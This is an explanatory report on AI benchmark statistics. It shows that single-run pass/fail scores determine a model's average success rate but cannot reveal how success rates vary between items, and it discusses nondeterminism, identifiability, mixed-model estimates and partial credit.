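# Why single-run AI benchmark scores cannot show how success rates vary between items

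## Items, attempts and the spread of success rates

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for deciding whether an answer passes. Most benchmark scores come from giving the model each question once. This measures the model's average success rate reasonably well but reveals almost nothing about how that rate varies between questions. A model that scores 60% might always pass some questions and always fail the rest, or it might have about a 60% chance of passing each one.

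### Running and scoring a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a typical benchmark, widely used to test software repair. Each of its 500 items is an issue from a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model reads the issue and edits the code. One try by one model at one item is an *attempt*, which scores 1 if the edited code passes the item's unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should) and 0 if it fails. A *run* is one attempt at every item, and the *single-run score* is the share of items passed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a single run as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards.

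A second run usually gives a different list of passes, because a language model generates text partly at random. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software should always take the most likely token, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds that this holds "at least theoretically".

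In practice it often fails to hold. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of the sums, so the same question can get a different answer depending on what other requests arrived at that moment. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding model ten times on SWE-bench Verified at temperature zero, and its score ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%.

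Small differences grow when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. In the same experiments, two attempts at one task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, gives partial credit for each task. On one task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Some of the randomness comes from outside the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow or unstable web services, time limits, retry rules and scoring programs that match answers only approximately.

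Results can vary between runs on a large part of a benchmark. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) covers 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that use a scientific simulator. In four runs with one GPT-5.1 setup, the agent got 40 questions wrong every time and 42 right every time. It got the other 118, or 59%, right in some runs and wrong in others.

### The item success rate

If outcomes vary from attempt to attempt, then for many items the answer to "can the model solve this item?" is a probability rather than a yes or no. The *item success rate*, p_i, is the probability that a given model, in a given setup, passes item i on one attempt.

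The success rate p_i depends on the model and the setup as well as the item. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defines the pass probability for each pair of model and item, but the probability also depends on the temperature, the instructions, the tools and the *scaffold*, which is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks, at the same temperature, in two scaffolds. It averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. Changing the scaffold, which is not part of the benchmark, therefore changed the average score by 28.6 percentage points, or about 143 of the 500 tasks in an average run.

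Temperature can also change success rates. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Item success rates therefore apply to one model in one setup, and anyone who changes the setup has to measure them again.

### A model in two stages

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) describes benchmarking as a process with two random stages, and the discussion below uses this two-stage model.

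1. Each item's success rate p_i comes from a distribution F, the *success-rate distribution*. Nobody knows F in advance.
2. Each attempt at item i passes with probability p_i and fails otherwise, independently of every other attempt.

The second stage assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. This is reasonable for a language model that begins each attempt with a blank context, because it can't remember earlier attempts as a person sitting the same exam twice would. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes this as an unusual advantage of experiments on language models.

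The mean of F is μ, the average success rate. The variance of F is σ², the average squared distance between an item's success rate and μ. This report calls σ² the *spread*. It is zero if all items have the same success rate.

The third quantity is the *within-item variance*, w, which measures how much the results of attempts at the same item vary by chance. An attempt at item i, with success rate p_i, has variance p_i(1 − p_i). This is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5, about 0.05 when p_i is 0.95, and zero when the model always passes or always fails. The average of this variance over items is w.

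The two variances are tied together. Writing E for an average over items,

w = E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²], and σ² = E[p²] − μ²,

so that w + σ² = μ − μ² = **μ(1 − μ)**.

The right-hand side is the total variance of a single attempt at a randomly chosen item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, obtains the same split from the law of total variance, which separates variation between groups from variation within them. Pass/fail marking is special because the average alone determines the total. A model with an average success rate of 60% has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, however much its success rates vary between items. For a given average, more variance between items therefore means less chance variance within them, by exactly the same amount.

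The last quantity is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), σ² / (σ² + w), the share of the total variance that lies between items. It runs from 0, when all items have the same success rate, to 1, when the agent either always passes or always fails each item. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary evaluations, both with 73% accuracy and a total variance of 0.197. The first has an ICC of 0.66, with 0.130 of the variance between items and 0.067 within them. The second has an ICC of 0.30, with 0.059 between items and 0.138 within them, so the agent is much more likely to change its result on a repeated question.

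They read a low ICC as a sign of either an inconsistent agent or tasks that differ too little in difficulty. For pass/fail items at a given average, these are the same condition because, by the identity, each implies the other. In NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US standards agency, for example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. The models' results were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, and the table questions also differed more from one another.

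Miller gives a case in which only the temperature changes. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its item success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then μ is 1/2, σ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. If setting the temperature to zero removes all chance, every item with a success rate above one half becomes a certain pass and every item below it a certain fail. The average score is still 1/2 and the total variance is still 1/4, but all of the variance is now between items, and F has changed from flat to two spikes at 0 and 1.

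### Accuracy on these items, or on items like them

Describing the items as "drawn from F" involves a choice about what the score is supposed to measure. In the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected score on exactly these items, the average of their p_i. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score over the wider population of similar items that these are taken to represent, which is μ in the two-stage model.

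The same 60% score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the uncertainty comes only from chance variation in the attempts. Generalized accuracy also depends on which items the benchmark's makers happened to include, so NIST reports wider error bars for it. A difference between two models can be clear in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

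The right target depends on the use. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test with a published list of questions, where only performance on that list matters. With most benchmarks, people want to know about performance on other items. Nobody needs those 500 GitHub issues fixed again, and people read the score as evidence about other software problems. This wider population is often a convenient fiction, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. But anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of "coding ability" is assuming some such population.

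The variance identity holds for both targets. For a fixed benchmark, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its items' success rates.

### Three models with the same score

A model that passes 300 of a benchmark's 500 items in one run scores 60%. At least three very different situations could produce that score.

In the *equal case*, every item has a success rate of 0.6, so which 300 items the model passed was due to chance alone. In the *polarised case*, the model always passes 300 of the items and never passes the other 200, so it would pass the same 300 in another run.

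The *mixed case* lies between them. Here the item success rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The mean is a/(a + b), and the smaller the two numbers are, the more the distribution concentrates near 0 and 1. The mixed case uses Beta(0.3, 0.2), whose mean is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Its graph is a lopsided U, higher near 1 than near 0. Out of 500 items, one would expect about 206 to have success rates above 0.9, about 110 to have success rates below 0.1, and about 184 to fall in between, where the result could go either way.

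| Case | Item success rates | σ² | w | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | all 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Mixed | Beta(0.3, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Polarised | 300 at 1, 200 at 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed case is an illustration, but a plausible one. Wang found that Beta distributions fit measured item success rates well, and that a + b tends to be smaller for more accurate models. The simplest version of that theory sets a + b to 1, which at a mean of 0.6 gives a spread of 0.12, somewhat less than the 0.16 here. But Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy before fitting the distributions. Where different items are hard for different models, pooling moves the rates towards the middle, so a single model's success rates will typically be more spread out than the pooled ones. Zhang and colleagues, who made 50 attempts per item with each of four models, found that success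 rates clustered near 0 and 1 on grade-school mathematics problems and were spread much more evenly on harder reasoning tests.

Retrying a failed item is worthwhile for a user in the equal case but a waste of time in the polarised one. The usual measures of repeated performance, pass@k (at least one of k attempts passes) and pass^k (all k pass), also differ across the three cases.

### Imprecise and unidentifiable

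There are two ways in which data can fail to settle a question, and they call for different remedies.

A familiar limitation of benchmark scores is imprecision, which more data reduces. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, a score of 60% on 500 items has a standard error, or typical error from chance, of √(0.24/500), about 2.2 percentage points. With 50,000 items, it would be about 0.2 points.

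The other concerns what the data could show even in unlimited amounts. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls a quantity *identifiable* from a kind of data if knowing the whole population from which the data come would tell us that quantity. Someone who weighs a closed bag of apples and pears a thousand times will learn the total weight to the gram but still not know how much of it is apples, because the weight of the apples is not identifiable from the weight of the bag.

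The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949, and the distinction has been central to econometrics since. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. Solving it requires either a different kind of data, which you could get by opening the bag, or a stronger assumption, such as the shop's word that it always packs equal weights of each.

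A second attempt at an old item provides a kind of data that single attempts at new items do not, even though each new item also adds just one attempt. Under the two-stage model, single attempts at more and more items identify μ, but they cannot separate the equal, mixed and polarised cases, however many items the benchmark has.

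## Why one attempt per item hides the spread

The proof needs only the two-stage model. It starts with one attempt at one item and extends to a whole run.

### The proof

Suppose a model makes one attempt at an item picked at random and passes with probability p, the item's success rate. Since p varies from item to item, the overall chance of a pass is μ, the mean of the success-rate distribution F. The only other outcome is a fail, which has probability 1 − μ. The result therefore has a Bernoulli distribution, which μ alone determines.

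The three models that score 60% all have the same chance of passing a randomly chosen item on one attempt. In the equal case, every item has a success rate of 0.6, so the chance is 0.6. In the polarised case, the item is a certain pass with probability 0.6 and a certain fail with probability 0.4, so the chance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. In the mixed case, the success rate comes from Beta(0.3, 0.2), which has a mean of 0.6, so the chance is also 0.6.

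For a whole run, write x_i for the result on item i, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If we knew all the success rates, the probability of a particular list of results would be the product, over items, of p_i for each pass and 1 − p_i for each fail. We don't know them, so we average over F. The success rates are independent draws from F, which means that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each pass therefore contributes a factor of μ and each fail a factor of 1 − μ. For a run with s passes on n items,

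P(x₁, …, xₙ) = E[p₁^x₁ (1 − p₁)^(1−x₁)] × … × E[pₙ^xₙ (1 − pₙ)^(1−xₙ)] = **μ^s (1 − μ)^(n−s)**.

This is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed results as a function of the unknown quantities. It depends on F only through μ. Gherardi works through the same integral in *No binomial overdispersion from variations at the individual level*, for a population of animals whose chances of surviving the year differ with age, sex and weight. The number of survivors has exactly the distribution it would have if every animal had the average chance.

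The probability that a run on 500 items passes a particular 300 and fails the rest is 0.6³⁰⁰ × 0.4²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. It is tiny because there are so many possible lists of results, but it is the same in the equal, mixed and polarised cases. Every other list also has the same probability in all three cases, whether there are 500 items or 50,000, so no statistical test or machine-learning method can tell the cases apart from such a list.

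With one attempt per item, each success rate p_i appears only to the first power, so averaging over items leaves only the mean, μ, and the spread drops out. A second attempt at the same item would introduce a p² term, whose average depends on the spread.

The proof treats the items as random draws. If we treat the benchmark as a fixed set of items, the spread does affect how much the score varies from run to run. A model that always passes the same 300 items scores exactly 300 every time, while a model with a success rate of 0.6 on every item typically lands about 11 items above or below 300. But seeing that difference takes more than one run, because any single total could come from a polarised benchmark. A total of 311, for example, could come from 311 certain passes. If someone starts out thinking that every level of accuracy is equally likely, a total of 300 has a probability of 1 in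 501 in both the polarised case and the equal case.

### No room for excess variance

With other kinds of data, statisticians often find hidden differences by looking for more variance than chance would produce. Suppose someone counts the typing errors on each page of a book. If errors occur independently and at the same rate on every page, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A variance well above the mean is a sign that some pages have higher error rates than others. Statisticians call this excess variance *overdispersion*.

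This method can't work on single pass/fail results. Since x is either 0 or 1, x² = x, so the variance of x is E[x²] − (E[x])² = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). Differences between items change only how this total divides into σ² and w. *A Model for Overdispersed Hierarchical Ordinal Data* (Ivanova, Molenberghs and Verbeke, 2013) likewise notes that independent binary results can't violate the expected relation between mean and variance, although independent counts from one distribution can.

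In a 2009 message, Jarrod Hadfield, who wrote the statistics program MCMCglmm, demonstrated this with two lines of code. Each line generates 1,000 zeros and ones, each with its own probability of being a one. The log-odds of these probabilities, ln(p/(1 − p)), are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is 1 in the first line, where almost none of the probabilities fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 10 in the second, where about three quarters do. Both lines produce about 500 ones in random order, so nobody could tell from the output which line produced it.

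Statisticians treated this result as common knowledge long before a proof was easy to find. Bolker (2011), in *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, asked a mailing list for a printed source after failing to find one in several standard textbooks. Bolker quoted a short argument by the statistician Peter Dalgaard that the mean of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 fixes its variance, even if p varies from one observation to the next. In a reply under the same title, White (2011) suggested section 4.5 of McCullagh and Nelder's textbook *Generalized Linear Models*. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007), in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses*, had already called it "well known" that no model can capture overdispersion in Bernoulli data. Do, Do and Nguyen (2024), in *Strong identifiability and parameter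 learning in regression with heterogeneous response*, describe it as trivial that a mixture of Bernoulli distributions is not identifiable. Their harder result is that other information about each observation can make such a mixture identifiable.

### What one run does fix

A single run does give an estimate of μ, and μ limits the spread. Because w is an average of p(1 − p), which is never negative, the identity w + σ² = μ(1 − μ) implies

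**0 ≤ σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ)**.

The spread is zero when all items have the same success rate, and it reaches the upper limit when every success rate is 0 or 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean μ can give any value in between, because its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + a + b) and a + b can be any positive number. In the mixed case, a + b = 0.5, so the variance is 0.24/1.5 = 0.16.

| Average success rate μ | Largest possible σ² | Largest possible standard deviation of item success rates |
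|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 points |
| 60% | 0.24 | 49 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 40 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 30 points |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 22 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10 points |

For most scores this limit is too loose to be useful. At a score of 60%, the standard deviation of the success rates could be anywhere from 0 to 49 percentage points. Measuring μ more precisely hardly narrows this range. With 500 items and a score of 60%, a 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 56% to 64%, and across that interval the upper limit on σ² only varies between about 0.23 and 0.25.

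A score near 0% or 100% tightly limits the amount of variance between items, because there is little variance of any kind, but it doesn't limit that variance's share of the total. At 99%, the model might have a 99% chance on every item, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0, or it might always fail one item in a hundred and always pass the rest, which gives a correlation of 1.

### The Bayesian version

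A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, which expresses what they should believe afterwards. For a single run,

posterior(μ, σ²) ∝ prior(σ² | μ) × prior(μ) × μ^s (1 − μ)^(n−s).

For any fixed μ, only the first factor depends on σ², so the posterior for the spread is the same as the prior. If someone knows that μ is 0.6 and gives the equal, mixed and polarised cases a probability of one third each, those probabilities will be the same after the run, whatever the results and however many items there are.

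Beliefs about the spread can still shift indirectly, through μ. For example, a score of 99% on a large benchmark makes a spread of 0.1 very unlikely, because the upper limit at that average is about 0.01. The average doesn't limit the ICC in this way. In the thread that Bolker started, Kent Holsinger described a Beta prior for p with mean π and variance θπ(1 − π), which makes θ the ICC. Holsinger pointed out that one observation can't estimate both π and θ. With single attempts at many items, we can estimate π, but we learn nothing about θ. If the prior for θ is uniform from 0 to 1 and independent of π, the posterior for θ is still uniform after one attempt at each of a million items.

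If a Bayesian program reports a narrow range for the ICC after one run, the narrowness comes from the prior. The same problem arises when estimating the size of a hidden population from overlapping lists of people, as Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They quote a warning that, without identifiability, some uncertainty is "not washed out as more data are collected".

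### Treating each result as a success rate

Two common calculations fail to recover the spread from a single run. The simpler one treats each item's result as an estimate of its success rate, p_i, and takes the variance of those estimates. Each estimate is unbiased, but the results vary by chance (w) as well as between items (σ²), so the calculation estimates σ² + w rather than σ².

For zeros and ones with an average of 0.6, that variance is always 0.24, the largest possible spread. The calculation gives 0.24 even in the equal and mixed cases, where the true spreads are 0 and 0.16. It is correct only in the polarised case, and it implies an ICC of 1 for every benchmark and every model.

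Fitting a smooth curve to single-attempt results doesn't reveal the spread. To study how Beta and Bernoulli distributions are related, Griffith (2024), in *Comments on the Bernoulli Distribution and Hilbe’s Implicit Extra-Dispersion*, fitted a Beta distribution to data on 400 bell pepper plants, 61 of which had a root disease. Each plant's disease status was a 0 or 1, which Griffith moved inwards by 10⁻¹⁶ so that a Beta distribution could describe the data. The fitted parameters, 0.0138 and 0.0767, put nearly all the probability very close to 0 or 1. Any list of zeros and ones would give a similar U shape, including one from plants that all had the same chance of infection.

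People make the same mistake when they read a single-run score of 60% as "the model can solve 300 of these 500 tasks". That describes the polarised case, in which the model always solves 300 tasks and never solves the other 200, but the score is no evidence for that case over the others.

### Estimates from mixed-model software

The flaw in the other calculation is harder to spot, because the calculation uses a method designed to estimate variance between groups. A *mixed model* is a regression in which each group of observations has its own random shift up or down, and the software estimates the variance of those shifts. If each item is a group with several attempts, the model is a sensible way to measure how much items differ. With one attempt per item, every group contains a single observation, and statisticians call the shift an observation-level random effect, as Hadfield explains in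 *Random effects*.

Such software usually assumes that the log-odds of success follow a normal distribution with some mean and standard deviation. A single-run score of 60% fits a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0, which would mean that every item has the same success rate. It fits a mean of about 2.6 and a standard deviation of 10 equally well, although about three quarters of items would then have success rates below 0.05 or above 0.95. A continuous range of pairs between these two has the same likelihood. If the program still reports a single value, that value comes from something other than the data. The source may be the prior, the starting values, or small errors in the program's approximation of the likelihood, which can create a peak where the true likelihood is flat.

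Users of these programs have run into this repeatedly. In *MCMCglmer categorical priors*, Hadfield (2011) advised one user that information about the observation-level variance "must come from the prior or from other data". Hadfield usually fixes it at 1, but added that another value would be equally valid. In *MCMCglmm, priorR and binomial distribution* (Madec, 2013), a doctoral student described the results when the program estimated this variance from yes/no data under a weak prior. The estimates were around 50 for the fixed effects and over 1,000 for the random effects, some as high as 14,000. With the variance fixed at 1, all of them fell between 0 and 24. Hadfield replied that the second version was correct because the likelihood doesn't identify the variance. Even in that version, the value of 1 is a convention that was not measured from the data.

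The assumed value also affects other estimates. Duffy used several programs to analyze yes/no data on families with several siblings each, so the data did contain information about differences between families. With the individual-level variance fixed at 1, MCMCglmm estimated the variance between families as 0.88. Another program, lmer, which Hadfield believed sets the individual-level variance to zero, estimated it as 0.56. Duffy then set the individual-level variance almost to zero in MCMCglmm and got 0.36, though the result should have been close to lmer's. Hadfield had warned that MCMCglmm's algorithm works badly near zero, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.56 is probably a numerical error rather than a difference in assumptions.

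Checking how well a model fits can't reveal the spread, because models that assume very different spreads can fit the data equally well. Similarly, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that models with identical fits can give arbitrarily different population estimates. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh found that analysts often include redundant overdispersion parameters in models for this kind of data, and suggested that they may do so because they think of a model as an algorithm.

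### Hilbe's objection

In an unpublished 2013 manuscript, which Griffith describes and defends, Joseph Hilbe, a statistician who wrote on logistic regression, disputed the claim that binary data can't be overdispersed. He started from data that everyone agrees can be overdispersed, such as the number of successes in each of several groups of trials. We can rewrite these counts as one row per trial, each with a 0 or a 1. The rows contain the same information as the counts, so Hilbe reasoned that if the counts are overdispersed, the rows must be too.

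Robert LaBudde had raised much the same objection, and answered it, in *overdispersion with binomial data?*, a 2011 discussion begun by Wahl. He wrote that splitting the counts into rows turns the overdispersion into clustering, with the group as the variable that records the clusters. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 100 items. We can store the results as 100 counts or as 500 rows of zeros and ones, and we can see the spread in either form as long as each row is labeled with its item. In a single run each item appears only once, so there are no clusters to examine.

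Older work also relied on groups of trials. Griffith credits Skellam (1948) with first using the beta-binomial distribution to account for excess variance. The title of Skellam's paper describes a probability of success that varies "between the sets of trials", and each set can contain many trials.

In defending Hilbe, Griffith also accepts the mathematics, and includes a proof that a Bernoulli variable whose success probability comes from a Beta distribution is an ordinary Bernoulli variable, with variance p(1 − p). Griffith argues that Hilbe's "implicit" overdispersion is in the underlying probabilities, and that rounding each outcome to 0 or 1 masks it. Griffith estimated those probabilities for the pepper plants from their positions in the field, a 20-by-20 grid where diseased plants tended to be near each other. In one model, the predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.22,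 compared with 0.17 for independent plants.

That is a legitimate way to learn how risk varies, but the information comes from the map. Without the plants' positions, the 400 results would show only that 61 plants had the disease. Hilbe and Griffith are right that binary observations can conceal a great deal of variation, and that correlations between them can reveal some of it. The proof applies to independent observations about which nothing else is known, so their arguments don't contradict it.

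Other apparent cases of overdispersion in binary data come from a poor regression model. In *accounting for overdispersion in binary GLMM in lme4*, a user told Bolker that data on the sex of offspring had a dispersion ratio of about 1.4, with a highly significant p-value. Bolker replied that overdispersion cannot be identified in such data unless several rows have identical predictors and can be added together. Czado's (2004) lecture notes on logistic regression warn that one standard measure of misfit can be high because of missing variables or outliers, or simply because the data are binary. O'Reilly's *Overdispersion*, a section of a textbook on logistic regression, gives two causes: a wrongly specified model and unobserved differences between groups rather than individuals.

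Among Gherardi's animals, a harsh winter lowers every animal's chance of survival at once, so the number of survivors varies more from year to year than a binomial distribution predicts. Differences between individual animals do not add this extra variation. In a benchmark, an unreliable web service could similarly lower the model's chances on every item on a given day. Scores would then vary more from run to run, but someone with only one run would just see a lower score.

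## Whether single-run AI scores meet the conditions of the proof

The proof that one run hides the spread depends on four conditions:

1. The model makes one attempt at each item.
2. Every attempt earns either a pass or a fail.
3. Results on different items are independent.
4. The marks are the only information available.

Many AI evaluations break at least one of the proof's conditions, but most of their scores still don't show how success rates vary between items. Breaking a condition does help when evaluators repeat the attempts or, for short answers, read the answer probabilities directly.

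The condition about information holds for anyone who sees only a published score. Evaluators usually have more information, such as the question text, the transcripts and other models' results. With extra assumptions, they can use it to recover part of the spread in success rates between items, which they can't do from the marks alone.

### What counts as one attempt

Evaluation software often sends a model several requests to get one mark. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, allows up to 30 automatic retries when a request to a model's server fails. A failed request produces no answer, so the retries don't add a second mark. They could change the success rate slightly if requests that need long answers fail more often, because the marked answers would then tend to be shorter.

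Some systems draft several answers and submit the most common one. This still counts as one attempt, but by a different system with its own success rates. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a true/false question right. A majority vote over 11 independent drafts would be right about 75% of the time. If the chance were 40%, the vote would be right only about 25% of the time. Voting therefore pushes success rates towards 0 and 1 and increases the spread, but a single run still gives only one mark per question. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in May 2026, rules out majority voting in its "single attempt" settings.

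Repeated grading doesn't count as repeated attempts either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how another AI model graded each response on DRACO, a test of research reports, five separate times. Averaging the grades reduces chance variation in the grading, but it can't show whether the tested model would write an equally good report on another attempt.

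The proof also assumes that nobody chose the published run for its result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Picking the best of several runs inflates a score even when the conditions stay the same, by an amount that depends on how much success rates vary between items. For a model that averages 60% on 500 items, the best of five runs would typically be about 2.5 points too high in the equal case, about 1.5 points too high in the mixed case and exactly right in the polarised case, where every run gives the same score. A reader who sees only the best run can't tell how much to subtract.

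### Temperature zero

If a system at temperature zero were truly deterministic, each item's success rate would be 0 or 1, and the spread would take its largest possible value, μ(1 − μ).

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the value of the spread comes from assuming determinism. The marks from one run would look the same if that assumption were false. The simplest way to check it is to run the benchmark again.

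When evaluators have tested the assumption, it has usually failed, as in the ten runs on SWE-bench Verified at temperature zero. Rounding differences from batching are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If one has a probability of 0.4001 and the other 0.3999, a very small change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the two answers can diverge.

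Longer outputs have more of these near-ties. Suppose one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie to flip between attempts. A one-token answer would almost never change, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens would have a 99% chance of at least one flip. Most flips may be harmless, such as a different word in a comment, but some will change the steps the agent takes next.

Bjarnason and colleagues also list parallel processing and hardware-specific optimizations as causes. They found variation at temperature zero both in models they ran on their own servers and in one they used through its developer's online service, so a fault in one installation is unlikely to be the cause.

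An agent's behavior can vary between attempts even if the model is deterministic. The agents in that study averaged about 31 tool calls per attempt. A tool might return its results in a different order, or a command might finish just before a time limit in one attempt and just after it in another. The model then receives different input and may respond differently.

More capable models aren't necessarily more deterministic. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on the reliability of AI agents, reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which increases variation between runs.

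Many leading models don't run at temperature zero. Artificial Analysis uses it for models that answer without extended reasoning, but sets the temperature to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. Anthropic uses its default sampling settings for most of the scores in its system card. A score from such a run gives no reason to assume that every item's success rate is 0 or 1.

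Evaluators can also try to remove chance by fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. If everything else is deterministic, a second run with the same seed will reproduce the first, so it gives no information about how often the model would pass with other seeds. Wang notes that fixing the seed leaves the expected score unchanged, while lowering the temperature can change it. He calls both methods brittle because they work only for exactly the same model.

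### Reading the success rate directly

For some multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can read the success rate from the model without running the question repeatedly. Suppose the correct answer is B and the model must reply immediately with a single letter. The model assigns a probability to each option before the software draws a letter. If B has a probability of 0.7, the item's success rate at temperature 1 is 0.7.

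Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* proposes using this probability as the score instead of the 0 or 1 from a random draw. This removes the chance variation within items and reveals how success rates vary across these questions, because the evaluator has each p_i itself. If three questions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their average is 0.6 and their variance is about 0.087. Scoring a whole benchmark this way would give every success rate in one pass, so the proof wouldn't apply.

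The method stops working when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning. After a page of reasoning that ends in "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a probability close to 1, even if half of its other attempts would have ended in C.

To get the item success rate, we would have to average over every chain of reasoning the model might produce:

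p_i = Σ P(reasoning) × P(correct answer | reasoning).

The sum has far too many terms to compute. With only two plausible choices at each of 1,000 tokens, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, or about 10³⁰¹. The evaluator sees only one chain, drawn at random. If the model is nearly certain of its answer by the end of that chain, the final probability is close to 0 or 1 and gives little more information than an ordinary right-or-wrong mark.

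An agent's task may have no single correct answer whose probability we could read. For example, many different code changes can pass the same tests. The result also depends on what the tools return, and the model's token probabilities don't include the chance that a web page fails to load. Some commercial services don't give users access to token probabilities.

Few current tests of leading models suit this method. None of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' main index is multiple choice. The company lists two multiple-choice tests outside the index, Global-MMLU-Lite and MMMU Pro, but it runs each question once and extracts the chosen letter from the text of the answer.

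### Partial credit

Some benchmarks give partial credit. Pass/fail scores with mean μ always have a total variance of μ(1 − μ), but the mean doesn't determine the variance of partial-credit scores, so these scores contain information that pass/fail scores lack.

When tasks are scored with partial credit, the spread of scores limits how much the tasks' expected scores can differ. Suppose a model averages 0.9 and its partial scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across tasks. The total variance is then 0.0025, so the variance between tasks' expected scores can't exceed 0.0025. For a pass/fail test with the same average, the limit would be 0.09. But with one attempt per task, we still can't separate differences between tasks from chance variation between attempts.

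Partial credit also measures something different from the chance of passing. If a legal memo must meet all 56 requirements to pass, a model that meets 55 on every attempt has an average partial score of 98% but a success rate of zero.

Scores with partial credit can be much higher than scores without it. The Legal Agent Benchmark consists of tasks that a law firm partner might give an associate. Each task has at least 23 marking criteria, with a median of 56. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 19.09% of attempts. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use through the screen, mouse and keyboard, the same model scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.

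The two legal figures together show that failures cluster. If the model had the same independent 90.81% chance on every criterion, it would meet all of them at most 11% of the time, even if every task had only the minimum of 23. The actual figure is 19%, so some attempts must miss many criteria while others miss none. Either some tasks are harder than others, or the model does better on some attempts at a task than on others. We can't tell which from these averages. Anthropic made five attempts per task, so its task-by-task results could help separate the two explanations, which results from a single attempt per task could not do.

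### Faults that a whole run shares

Results on different items can also share a cause, such as overloaded servers that make more attempts time out throughout a run. The marks are then not independent, because a failure on one item is evidence that the servers are overloaded, and so that the attempt on the next item is more likely to fail too.

This breaks a condition of the proof, but it doesn't reveal the spread. Let z stand for the circumstances of a particular run, such as the load on the servers, and μ_z for the model's average success rate under them. If the items are otherwise independent, the probability of a particular list of results with s passes on n items is

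P(x₁, …, xₙ | z) = **μ_z^s (1 − μ_z)^(n−s)**.

This is the formula from the proof with μ_z in place of μ. If we don't know z, we average the formula over the possible circumstances, but the result still doesn't depend on how success rates vary between items. A single run estimates μ_z, the average under that day's conditions, so it is even less informative about the model's usual performance than it would be under the simple theory.

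The usual error bars don't include the uncertainty from conditions that all items in a run share. If those conditions make the average score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a 60% score on 500 items rises from 2.2 to about 3 points. With 50,000 items it is still about 2 points, because adding items doesn't average out the conditions they share.

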